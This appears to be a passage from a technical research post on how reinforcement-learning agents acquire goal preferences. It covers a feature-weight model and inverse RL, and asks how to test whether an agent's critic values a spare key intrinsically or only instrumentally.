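Brown and Young model this with one weight per feature. In a simplified version, an object's score is the sum of its features' weights, and training raises the weights of the current goal's features equally until the goal's score reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 2 and all weights start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 1 each. If the next goal is a black diamond, black and diamond also rise to 1, and the red cross keeps its score of 2. If the next goal is instead a red diamond,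 it already scores 1 for being red, so red rises to 1.5 and diamond only to 0.5. The old feature gets stronger and limits how much the new one gains, as it did in the real agents. The full model predicted the preferences of agents from training sequences it hadn't been fitted to. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences.

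Other methods derive rewards from values by inverting the Bellman equation. But *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* both infer the values from demonstrations instead of taking them from a trained agent's critic. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) warns that the reward such a method finds may not be the only one that fits the behaviour.

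The same inversion could directly test a real critic for intrinsic values. Suppose a critic values a spare key at 0.5 on every step, with no chests left and a discount of 0.99. The implied reward for holding the key is 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.005 per step. The game gives no such reward, so the critic seems to assign value to the key itself.

The same 0.5 could also be a purely instrumental value based on a false expectation. A spare key would be worth 0.5 if the critic's forecast included about a 1 percent chance on each step of finding another chest worth 1. The inversion assumes the true dynamics, so it attributes the whole discrepancy to the reward. P-learning, the method from *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, would attribute it to the dynamics instead. But P-learning would be hard to apply here because it generally needs values for many goals in a stochastic environment, and an agent trained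 only to open chests has learned values for one.
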